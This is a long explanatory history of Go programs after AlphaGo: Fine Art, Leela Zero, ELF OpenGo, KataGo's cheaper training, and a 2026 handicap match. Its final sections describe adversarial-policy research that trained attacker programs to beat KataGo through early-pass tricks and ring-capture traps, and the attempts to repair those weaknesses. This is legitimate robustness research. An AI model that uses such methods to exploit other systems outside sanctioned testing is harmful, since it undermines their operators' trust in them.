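In March 2017 Fine Art entered the UEC Cup and won all 11 of its games in a field of 30, beating Zen twice and also defeating darkforest and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo did not enter, so the tournament could not confirm the suggestion in AI Business that Fine Art might be better, and Master had already beaten Ke three times without loss. Still, the leading programs were much stronger than in 2013 and 2014, when professionals gave the best programs of the UEC Cup four stones. In 2017 both Fine Art and Zen beat Ichiriki Ryo, a Japanese 7-dan professional, without a handicap.

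The American Go E-Journal reported that Hassabis said at the Wuzhen summit in May 2017 that Fine Art and Zen had reached around 9-dan level with similar deep-learning techniques. If he meant professional 9 dan, Fine Art was close to AlphaGo Lee's strength about a year after the match in Seoul, although the evidence is thin. Fine Art's developer, Tencent, did not have DeepMind's account of what had changed between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, so it must have found much of the improvement independently.

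The evidence from January 2018 is better. After an upgrade on 10 January, Fine Art gave professionals a two-stone handicap in 34 games and won 30. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie at that handicap in 77 moves on the Fox server, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. Ke admitted that Fine Art was as strong as he was even when it gave him two stones.

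Fine Art's 30 wins in 34 games correspond to a lead of about 350 Elo points over opponents who had a two-stone handicap. Two stones are worth one to one and a half free moves, depending on the komi. At Labelle's rough 300 points per free move, Fine Art would have led the same opponents by about 650 to 800 points in even games. Master's 60 online wins imply a lead of at least 516 points, so the two programs have similar records against people. DeepMind's own ratings placed Master more than 1,200 points above the best professionals, which would leave Fine Art well behind, but those ratings come mostly from games between related programs.

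A strong professional could still win with a two-stone handicap. Li Qincheng beat Fine Art that way in November 2018, in an exhibition after he won Tencent's tournament. A participant in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) pointed out that Li still seemed to be giving 7.5 points of komi, which would make the real handicap smaller than a standard two-stone one. The same may be true of the January games.

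### Leela Zero and PhoenixGo

Fine Art and Zen were proprietary, so players could use only what their owners chose to offer. The AlphaGo Zero paper made an open program more practical, because its method was simple enough for one programmer to write most of the code. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had earlier written the Go program Leela, released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, within a week of the paper.

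The difficulty was the computation. Tian estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a talk about Facebook's later attempt, that one GPU would need 15.5 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Pascutto's project, Leela Zero, spread the work among volunteers, who donated time on their own GPUs. It began with a small network and moved to larger ones during training. On 25 April 2018 its network had 15 residual blocks with 192 filters each, compared with 20 blocks in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Leela Zero was then the strongest Go program that the public could download.

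In 2018, Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program separate from Fine Art. It used AlphaGo Zero's design and came with a trained network, so users did not have to repeat the training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rated PhoenixGo and two other open programs, AQ and MiniGo, as similar in performance to Leela Zero.

### ELF OpenGo

Yuandong Tian, who had written darkforest, and his colleagues at Facebook began reproducing AlphaGo Zero early in 2018. On 2 May they released the code and trained network of ELF OpenGo (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*).

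They had tested a prototype against four South Korean professionals:

| Player | World rank | Result for ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Ji-seok | 3 | 5–0 |
| Shin Jin-seo | 5 | 5–0 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 | 5–0 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 | 5–0 |

ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against professionals by the day of its release. It ran on a single GPU and spent 50 seconds on each move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and it did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had unlimited time. A typical game took three or four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

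These 20 games were a fairer test of human players than any of AlphaGo's, because time pressure could not explain the losses. Master's 60 online games had been fast, and AlphaGo had played only 13 slow formal games against individuals. By the method used for Master, a 20–0 score implies a lead of at least 317 Elo points with 95% confidence. This lower bound is below Master's because there were fewer games, and the games are not fully independent because each professional played five.

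The team also played the prototype against Leela Zero's network of 25 April, with 50 seconds a move for both. The team first announced a score of 200–0, then found that a setup mistake had given Leela Zero less time than intended. The prototype won the corrected match 198–2 and a longer one 980–18, a lead of about 700 Elo points.

That figure gives a rough estimate of Leela Zero's strength. If ELF OpenGo was 700 points above Leela Zero and at least 317 above the professionals, Leela Zero was at most about 380 points weaker than the professionals, and may have been stronger. DeepMind's figures give a similar estimate. The three-day AlphaGo Zero, which ELF OpenGo copied, was at least 607 points above AlphaGo Lee, so if the copy was as good as the original, Leela Zero was near AlphaGo Lee's strength by April 2018. This estimate is crude because the 700-point and 607-point gaps both come from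 lopsided matches between programs of similar design.

The prototype was of little use to researchers because the team had changed the code during training and could not repeat the run. They therefore trained a second network from scratch with fixed settings. This run used 2,000 GPUs to play the training games and eight more to adjust the weights, and it produced about 20 million games in 16 days. Tian and colleagues report that the network reached superhuman strength after nine days, and their final version was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts the total computation at about 74 GPU-years. In February 2019 Facebook released the network with all 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks, according to its *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019).

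### What DeepMind had left out

Tian's slides sum up DeepMind's results as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". The papers gave the network's design, the loss and the training loop in detail, but they left out several settings that a copy needs:

- The exploration constant c in the search formula. DeepMind had published a value of 5 for AlphaGo Fan but none for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. Facebook's team tried several and chose 1.5.
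- The number of imaginary losses that keep parallel simulations apart. AlphaGo Fan had used three. In Facebook's tests a program with three won only 36% of its games against the same program with one, a loss of about 100 Elo points.
- The number of recent games from which AlphaZero drew its training positions. The team used AlphaGo Zero's 500,000.
- The number of processors that played AlphaGo Zero's training games, which was the largest part of the cost.

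Other problems appeared only in practice. Early in training the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned games it might have won. White's wins then filled the training data and could have reinforced the mistake. The team corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins.

For a time, a bug gave the move probabilities only 1/362 of their proper weight in the training loss, so the network learned to predict winners much faster than moves. It still reached about amateur dan level but then improved extremely slowly. This agrees with DeepMind's 2016 tests, in which AlphaGo Fan was hundreds of Elo points weaker without a policy network.

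### What the copy showed about training

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero's improvement as smooth. Tian and colleagues found large swings in strength when they tested successive networks against a fixed opponent, and the swings did not shrink when they made the weight adjustments smaller. Between 300,000 and 400,000 training batches, the program got weaker, but a rating calculated only from games against its immediate predecessors kept rising. AlphaGo Zero's smooth curve may reflect a steadier run, since DeepMind tested each new network against the old one before adopting it, which Facebook did not do in its second run.

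Ladders remained a weakness. Throughout training, the researchers tested the network on 100 positions from online games that contained a ladder. It improved, got worse when the team reduced the size of the weight adjustments, and then recovered, but it never stopped making mistakes. Running four times as many simulations helped but did not eliminate them. Tian explained that a ladder has only one correct line of play, which is long, so information about its outcome spreads back to the first move very slowly. He thought the program was strong anyway because it chose other moves that avoided these situations.

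The team also compared the network's choices with those of the strong prototype at different stages of the game, to test whether such a program learns backwards from the end. Opening moves lagged behind the rest, but the network learned moves 61 to 120 and 121 to 180 at almost the same speed, so learning backwards is at most part of the explanation.

Facebook's experiments also showed why later groups preferred AlphaZero's training loop to AlphaGo Zero's. In AlphaZero's loop, the newest network always plays the training games. Facebook trained a small network for 12 hours with each loop on the same hardware, and the one trained with AlphaZero's loop won all 100 games against the other. AlphaGo Zero's loop makes machines abandon unfinished games and wait for test matches, and removing those delays increased the number of training games more than fivefold.

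Doubling the number of search simulations still added about 200 Elo points to the finished network's strength overall, but the gain was larger for White. The side with twice the simulations won 80 to 90% of its games as White and only 55 to 75% as Black, and the benefit to Black almost vanished at the largest simulation counts. This is probably because a komi of 7.5 favours White between programs this strong, so Black often starts from a position that extra search cannot save.

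### How long the lags were

| Program and date | AlphaGo version of similar strength | Time since that version's games | Time since DeepMind published its method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen, November 2016 | Fan | 13 months | 10 months |
| Fine Art, March 2017 | Lee | 12 months | not yet published |
| Fine Art, January 2018 | Master, or somewhat weaker | 12 months | 3 months |
| Leela Zero, April 2018 | Lee | 25 months | 6 months |
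| ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | Zero (three-day run) | no public games | 6 months |

The two companies with private programs were each about a year behind. The row for ELF OpenGo is the least certain because the comparison has no shared opponents. Tian and colleagues call their program "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, based on the identical design and the 20–0 score. The true lag was longer than six months, because journal review takes months and DeepMind must have finished its run well before October 2017.

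All these dates are when a program showed its strength in public, and it may have reached that strength earlier. By 2019 the lag behind the published AlphaGo programs hardly mattered to players, because anyone with a good graphics card could run a superhuman program. David Wu's KataGo soon made it possible to train one with much less computation.

### What open programs changed for players

Professionals could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but their play did not improve much for more than a year. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves from official games by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, it used the Go program Leela Zero to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played Leela Zero's choice. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage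 points.

The gap shrank very slightly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and markedly after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Nearly all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. Later positions vary more from game to game, so it is harder for players to reuse what they learn from a program.

A second paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), used South Korea's military service as a natural experiment. Conscripts had no access to the programs during their 18 to 24 months of service. Players with access improved significantly, while those without it did not. Soldiers presumably also have less time to study Go, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the programs.

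The paper suggests that open programs helped because players could see their reasoning. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it chose, while Leela Zero showed the alternatives it had considered, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and the continuation it expected. Karlsson, a Swedish essayist, doubts this. His impression from online forums is that players mostly look for moves where the estimate suddenly drops, and he suspects they gained more from seeing a huge number of strong moves than from following the reasoning. A strong amateur who replied to him thought both could be true. A player who suspects that a recommended move has a refutation can play it and see how the program answers, which nobody can do with a game record.

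The date of the change is less clear than the three periods suggest. Leela Zero had not yet learned to play well when it was released, so it can hardly have taught professionals anything in its first weeks. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, who instead place the start of the improvement in early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. They found a gain of more than half a percentage point within a year and two points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. Master's 60 games also appeared in January 2017 and gave professionals far more material than AlphaGo's few games of 2016. In both studies, the improvement still came after players could consult a strong program themselves, not straight after the match in Seoul.

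Another difficulty with using Leela Zero as the judge is that players who memorise its openings will score better even where the moves it favours are no better than the alternatives. Karlsson reports that the researchers later estimated that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice. Shin et al. (2023) also found that players tried previously unseen moves more often after superhuman programs appeared, and that these moves became associated with better decisions.

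In early 2018 the referee of an online European team championship accused a player of getting help from an AI program during a game, according to Vazquez Nunez. Open programs such as Leela Zero were only about a month old when he played the game, but Pascutto's earlier program, Leela, already existed. Sixth Tone (2018) reported that China's national team adopted Fine Art as its official training program that year.

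## How did KataGo make training so much cheaper?

In June 2019 KataGo, a program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after about 1.4 GPU-years of computation. Facebook had used 74 GPU-years to train ELF OpenGo. KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic method of learning from scratch through self-play, but it needed less computation because Wu changed the training games, the network and what the network had to predict.

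### The 19-day run

KataGo's first serious run, in February 2019, used up to 35 GPUs for a week and reached barely superhuman strength. The run Wu describes in the final version of his paper passed that level in three and a half days. It lasted 19 days in total, used at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games.

Like Leela Zero, KataGo began with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved. Wu assumes that the cost of evaluating a position grows with the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters, which gives the third column here:

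| Blocks and filters | Played training games until day | Cost per evaluation | Elo difference from ELF OpenGo | Wu's rough description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 96 | 0.75 | 4% | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 and 128 | 1.75 | 13% | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 and 192 | 7.5 | 42% | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 and 256 | 19 | 100% | +76 | superhuman |

KataGo's last network was the same size as ELF OpenGo's. It won three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, with 239 wins when both sides had 1,600 simulations a move, and 246 and 254 wins in the two matches with equal time. Those scores correspond to leads of 69 to 96 Elo points.

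### Getting more out of each game

A network learns two skills from self-play, and they benefit from different kinds of games. It learns to predict winners from a single result per game, so many quick games are best. It learns to choose moves by imitating the search, but it learns little from a shallow search, which rarely departs from the network's first choice. AlphaZero compromised by using 800 simulations for every move.

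KataGo randomly varied the number of simulations it ran per move. After the first two days, it searched a quarter of its moves with up to 1,000 simulations and the rest with up to 200, and kept only the deeply searched positions for training. The average limit was 400 simulations a move, half of AlphaZero's, but every recorded search was deeper than AlphaZero's. Wu also tried fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600, and all did worse than the random mixture.

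The second technique concerns exploration. Wu noticed that when AlphaGo Zero's random noise led the search to a good move that the network disliked, the move often looked bad after its first simulation, and the search then dropped it. KataGo therefore guarantees every move that has received a simulation a minimum number of them:

minimum = √(2 · P · N)

where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 5% gets at least 3 of the first 100 simulations and at least 10 of the first 1,000, so its guaranteed share falls from about 3% to 1%.

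Most of these moves are bad, and the network learns to match each move's share of the simulations, so the extra simulations would teach it to favor bad moves. Before training, KataGo removes up to the guaranteed minimum from every move except the most-simulated one, stopping at the point where the ordinary selection formula would have chosen the move anyway. A move that turned out well therefore keeps its simulations, while the others lose those they got only because of the guarantee.

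### Giving the network more to predict

A game's result gives a network little information about what it misjudged. If White loses because one large group died in a corner, the result shows only that White's position was worse than the network predicted. KataGo's network also had to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. Its ownership errors in that game would be concentrated in that corner, so training could correct the right part of its judgement from fewer examples.

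The score and ownership can be read directly from any game played to the end. AlphaZero resigned hopeless games, whereas KataGo played them out with fewer simulations. In Wu's tests, the extra predictions still helped after the network had learned to judge the board well, up to roughly professional strength, which he expected to surprise people.

KataGo's network also predicted the opponent's reply to each move. In 2015, Tian and Zhu had trained darkforest to predict several future moves at once, and Wu adapted the idea to self-play. The prediction had a small weight in training, and the program never used it to choose moves.

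### Seeing the whole board

Convolutional filters are small, so information has to pass through many layers to cross the board. This suits local fights but not a ko, where the best move may depend on threats anywhere on the board. In two or three of its blocks, KataGo's network took the average and maximum of some of its grids over the entire board and used these numbers to adjust its other grids at every point. Wu calls this global pooling. He points out that it could also help in other strategy games, where good players choose simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind.

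Wu also restored some of the hand-made inputs that DeepMind had removed. The network received the number of liberties of each group, whether a ladder would capture it, and which areas were safe even if their owner always passed. These inputs describe consequences of the rules rather than good strategy, but a program for another game could not use them.

### What each technique was worth

Wu tested each technique by training KataGo for about two days without it. He compared the versions' strength after the same amount of self-play computation and estimated how many times as much computation each reduced version needed to catch up. These factors multiply, so the last column gives each technique a share of the combined effect in proportion to the logarithm of its factor.

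| Technique removed | Elo loss | Extra computation needed | Share of the measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number of simulations | 87 | 1.37× | 14% |
| Forced exploration and its removal from the target | 53 | 1.25× | 10% |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60× | 21% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× | 12% |
| Predicting score and ownership | 190 | 1.65× | 23% |
| Go-specific inputs and two shortcuts for ending games | 161 | 1.55× | 20% |

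The first four techniques are general and together reduce the computation by a factor of about 3.6. The last two are specific to Go and give another factor of 2.6, although Wu argues that the idea behind the ownership prediction applies wherever a result is made up of smaller parts. Combined, all six give a factor of 9.1, which leaves a factor of 5.5 unexplained if the full saving was fiftyfold.

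Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still gaining in value when the two-day tests stopped. He attributes part of the remainder to engineering differences between his system and Facebook's. Every test also used the growing networks, so the tests could not measure how much those saved. Removing one technique at a time understates the total if another can partly replace it, as with AlphaGo Fan's two networks.

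### How solid is the fiftyfold figure?

Two calculations support it. The simpler one compares hardware. Facebook used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, and Wu used about 27 of them for 19 days, so Facebook used a little over 50 times as much GPU time. But this includes any time that Facebook's GPUs spent waiting, and there are more opportunities for delay in a system of 2,000 GPUs than in one of 27.

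To avoid that problem, Wu also estimated how many evaluations each program made in self-play, weighted by the size of the network. This also gave a factor of about 50. Much of the difference comes from KataGo playing fewer games with fewer simulations per move. ELF OpenGo played about 20 million games at 1,600 simulations a move, while KataGo played 4.2 million with an average limit of 400, a factor of 19. KataGo's smaller networks, which played 2.5 million of its games, account for part of the rest.

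KataGo's reduction in computation also depends on which system it is compared with. DeepMind's three-day AlphaGo Zero run used a network of the same size and the same number of simulations as ELF OpenGo, but played only 4.9 million games, about a quarter as many. If the two networks were equally strong, KataGo's reduction would be about twelvefold relative to AlphaGo Zero, rather than the fiftyfold reduction relative to ELF OpenGo. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether they were. Wu also puts AlphaZero's run at 41 TPU-years, but comparing that with KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years would require a way to convert computing time between the two chips.

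Wu estimates that KataGo needed a tenth of the compute that Leela Zero did. This estimate is even rougher, because some of Leela Zero's data had disappeared, bugs had slowed its early training, and it had learned partly from ELF OpenGo's games, whose compute he didn't count.

KataGo showed that AlphaZero's training used far more computation than was needed to reach that strength, and that a small team could get there in under three weeks. It doesn't show that DeepMind could have done the same in 2017. KataGo's run came about 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. By then Wu knew that learning from random play would work, could borrow improvements from other replications, and had strong public programs to test against. The 1.4 GPU-years also exclude the February run, which used up to two-thirds of a GPU-year, and earlier experiments on professional games that led to global pooling and the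 ownership prediction. The general techniques might help in other games, but Wu tested them only on Go.

### Later runs

KataGo's third run, between December 2019 and June 2020, overtook the June 2019 network after 12 to 14 days on the same number of GPUs, an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 2 times according to KataGo's notes on its runs. The run then continued on up to 46 GPUs and lasted 157 days in all. It used about 18 GPU-years, based on the number of GPUs in use at each stage. That is 13 times the compute of the 19-day run but a quarter of ELF OpenGo's.

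The best 20-block network from this run was rated 737 Elo points above the 20-block network of June 2019, and a 40-block network was 1,011 points above it, all at 1,200 simulations a move. The 40-block network gained 229 of those points in the last 12 days, mostly because Wu's team made the weight adjustments smaller. The ratings come mainly from games between KataGo's own networks.

Although KataGo needs relatively little computing to reach a given strength, its present strength has taken far more than the original 19-day run. Since 28 November 2020, volunteers have continued the training on their own computers. By autumn 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site. The site gives no total for GPU time, but the volunteers have produced 22 times as many training positions as the 19-day run, which would come to about 31 GPU-years if each position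 had taken the same GPU time. Larger networks played most of the games, so the true figure is probably well above that and could exceed ELF OpenGo's 74.

The networks have changed several times. In January 2022 the volunteers moved to a 60-block network, and a year later an 18-block network with a more efficient design matched its strength while running faster. KataGo's *Releases* describes a version that detects when different orders of moves lead to the same position and searches that position only once. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a six-block network from 2025 that may equal or beat many of the project's old ten-block ones with the same number of simulations, using about a seventh of the computation per evaluation by Wu's formula.

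In August 2026 the training games switched to transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which every point on the board can directly use information from every other point. This addresses the same limitation that global pooling does. The strongest network on the site is now a transformer, and its developers think training problems are still limiting the new design.

### KataGo against the best player in 2026

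The best recent evidence of KataGo's strength against people is a match in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chose a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son) quotes him as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

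The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had also prepared for months. Still, 20 seconds reportedly let KataGo examine 26,000 variations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), far more than the 1,200 simulations behind its 2020 ratings. Before the match, some analysts had thought people might need a six-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

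Three games are too few to measure Shin's chances precisely. A player with only a 14% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 5% of the time, and Shin said he was not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But even a 14% chance is hard to reconcile with the programs' ratings. ELF OpenGo's prototype led Korean professionals by at least 317 Elo points, the June 2019 KataGo was stronger, and the 2020 version was about 1,000 points stronger again, which suggests a lead of more than 1,400 Elo points over professionals. At Labelle's rough rate for professionals, 18 points on the board are worth about 400 Elo points. Adding the 320 or so implied by a 14% chance gives KataGo a lead over Shin of only about 700.

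Shin is stronger than most of the professionals who played ELF OpenGo, and players have learned a lot from programs since 2018. A free move may also be worth much more at this level than Labelle estimated. The most likely main reason, though, is that a program's gains against related programs overstate its gains against people, which was already a problem in judging AlphaGo's later versions.

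## Were the programs superhuman in every kind of position?

Shin beat KataGo at two stones by playing good Go. That match, like the other matches and ratings described so far, measures a program's average strength, which is how often it wins against people or programs that simply play as well as they can. A program's worst-case strength is how often it wins against the opponent best suited to beating it, even if that opponent loses to everyone else. Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if such an opponent can do better against it than against perfect play.

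Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, even though idealised forms of it provably settle on a strategy that nobody can exploit. These forms keep searching for ways to beat their current strategy, which gave some reason to hope that self-play would remove the weaknesses. But a real program only meets opponents that share its misjudgements. If both sides treat a certain kind of endangered group as safe, neither attacks it, and the training games contain nothing to correct the mistake.

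### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit because it was the strongest public program. Their attacking program's network started from random weights and had only 6 blocks, against KataGo's 40. The attacker could make only legal moves. It could also give positions to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights.

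The attacker trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, a self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The attacker's network would have predicted KataGo's replies poorly, so its search used KataGo's network for them instead.

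A random player never beats KataGo, so the attacker first played early, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the latest network (from June 2022) playing without search, the team gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 simulations a move.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The attacker took one corner and left scattered stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. People would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the Tromp-Taylor rules leave them on the board, so the empty areas around them count for neither player. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by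 86.

This looks like a technicality, though KataGo had trained under these rules and was playing by its own settings. The trick failed once KataGo searched 32 or more simulations a move, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely. The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which found a much more serious weakness.

### Rings of stones

The second attacker builds a small, weak group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, and capturing the weak group inside would usually be enough, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture.

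These are the results against the June 2022 network, without the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network reaches superhuman strength at about 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

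More search helped, but not reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to win. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo had played a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it found the right move in eight. But an attacker trained against deeper search set traps an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations a move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

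The attacker took 2,223 days of computing on one V100 GPU, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of what KataGo had used. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who included several of the same researchers, put the share at 10% because they estimated KataGo's total to be higher. Still, the attack used over four times as much GPU time as KataGo's 19-day run of 2019.

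That computation produced a weak Go player. The attacker played more than 2,300 games on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, and a novice on the team beat it. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo, a superhuman program, would put it about 620 points above KataGo. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they cannot describe a player that beats KataGo and loses to beginners, or reveal this kind of weakness in KataGo.

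### A person wins with the same plan

Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the plan himself. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. A program had found the plan, but he played without a computer's help, as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* also reports. By the method used earlier for AlphaGo's scores, 14 wins in 15 imply a win rate of at least 72% with 95% confidence.

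Pelrine then gave the program three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

His games followed the same steps as the attacker's. He set up the inner group, lured the program into surrounding it, closed the outer ring and secured the capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game, which takes some skill at Go.

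### Did other programs have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues ran the attacker, without any further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, both with enough search to be superhuman. It won 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% of 132 against Leela Zero. These are low rates, but a 17-kyu player should never win such a game. The attacker also used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were constantly wrong.

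People did better because they could adapt the plan to the opponent. Players have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and the open program Sai. Tseng and colleagues also list the Chinese program Golaxy. Separate teams built several of these programs, so the cause is probably something in their common approach.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022, soon after Wang and colleagues first posted their results, by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with a ring trap under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in more examples. With this training, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games by May 2023, even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

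The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it started winning again:

| KataGo network | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (before the repair) | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
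| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The table shows that 17 months of training on ring positions had not removed the weakness. Each row has a different attacker, so the table does not show that KataGo became easier to exploit after 2023. A separate attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This attack worked less well against deeper search.

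Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo against an attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had already met, but the last attacker, trained specifically against it, still won 59% of games at 4,096 simulations. A fresh attacker, which used only 5% as much compute as the defended program, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo about 115 Elo points weaker in ordinary games, as the original undefended version won 66% of its games against the final one.

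Defending against an attack that the developers already know takes little computation. Training each new attacker takes far more, 18 times as much in total over the nine rounds. But the network learns about particular rings, and a variation that a person would see as the same trick defeats it again.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 simulations a move, it was about as strong as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations a move. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations a move.

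Convolution is therefore not the only cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play. The result is weak evidence of how little compute an attacker would need to beat a strong transformer, because this attacker used nearly five times as much as its target.

That matters in 2026 because KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks only up to the one from May 2024, so their results do not settle whether the current one still misjudges rings. It has had two more years of training, but the change of design alone is probably not enough to fix the problem. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in *go lives* (Lantz, 2026), says that members of an online computer Go community look for positions that KataGo misreads, usually very complicated life-and-death problems, so that it can train on them.

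### What is left of the superhuman claim

KataGo is still strong in ordinary games. Morse says Fine Art wins about 90% of its fast games against professionals who take a two-stone handicap. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone handicap to play evenly with today's KataGo. Even Shin put his chances at about 10% before the match.

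Shin did benefit from knowing his opponent. In the second game KataGo chose a long, complicated corner sequence. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without error, and it settled a quarter of the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. According to Morse, KataGo's search treats such a sequence as difficult because it does not account for the possibility that a person may have memorised it. Players commonly prepare this way against each other too, and it gained Shin far less than the ring trick gained Pelrine.

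The June 2022 KataGo was superhuman in even games against the best players as long as nobody knew about its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. Once the strategy for exploiting it was public, a strong amateur could beat the same program almost every time, and a professional could presumably do so too. The claim that KataGo was superhuman therefore holds against opponents who play normal Go, but not against every opponent.

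Players had beaten programs through their weaknesses before. Dickhut learned how to handle Crazy Stone within one match in 2014, and Lee found a move in game four that AlphaGo answered badly. The weakness to rings stayed hidden longer. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Their attacker needed about a million games to reach its strength.

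The test is arguably unfair, since a person who lost to the trick once would not lose to it fourteen times. KataGo's weights are fixed, so it learns nothing between games. That is a fair defence of its general understanding of Go, but most people use a program with its weights fixed.

The question remains open for AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private replica of AlphaZero trained with the original code. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations a move. They estimate that the replica's strength with 800 simulations was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman, so this result is less striking than the one against KataGo. AlphaGo Zero learned in nearly the same way as AlphaZero and probably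 had similar weaknesses.

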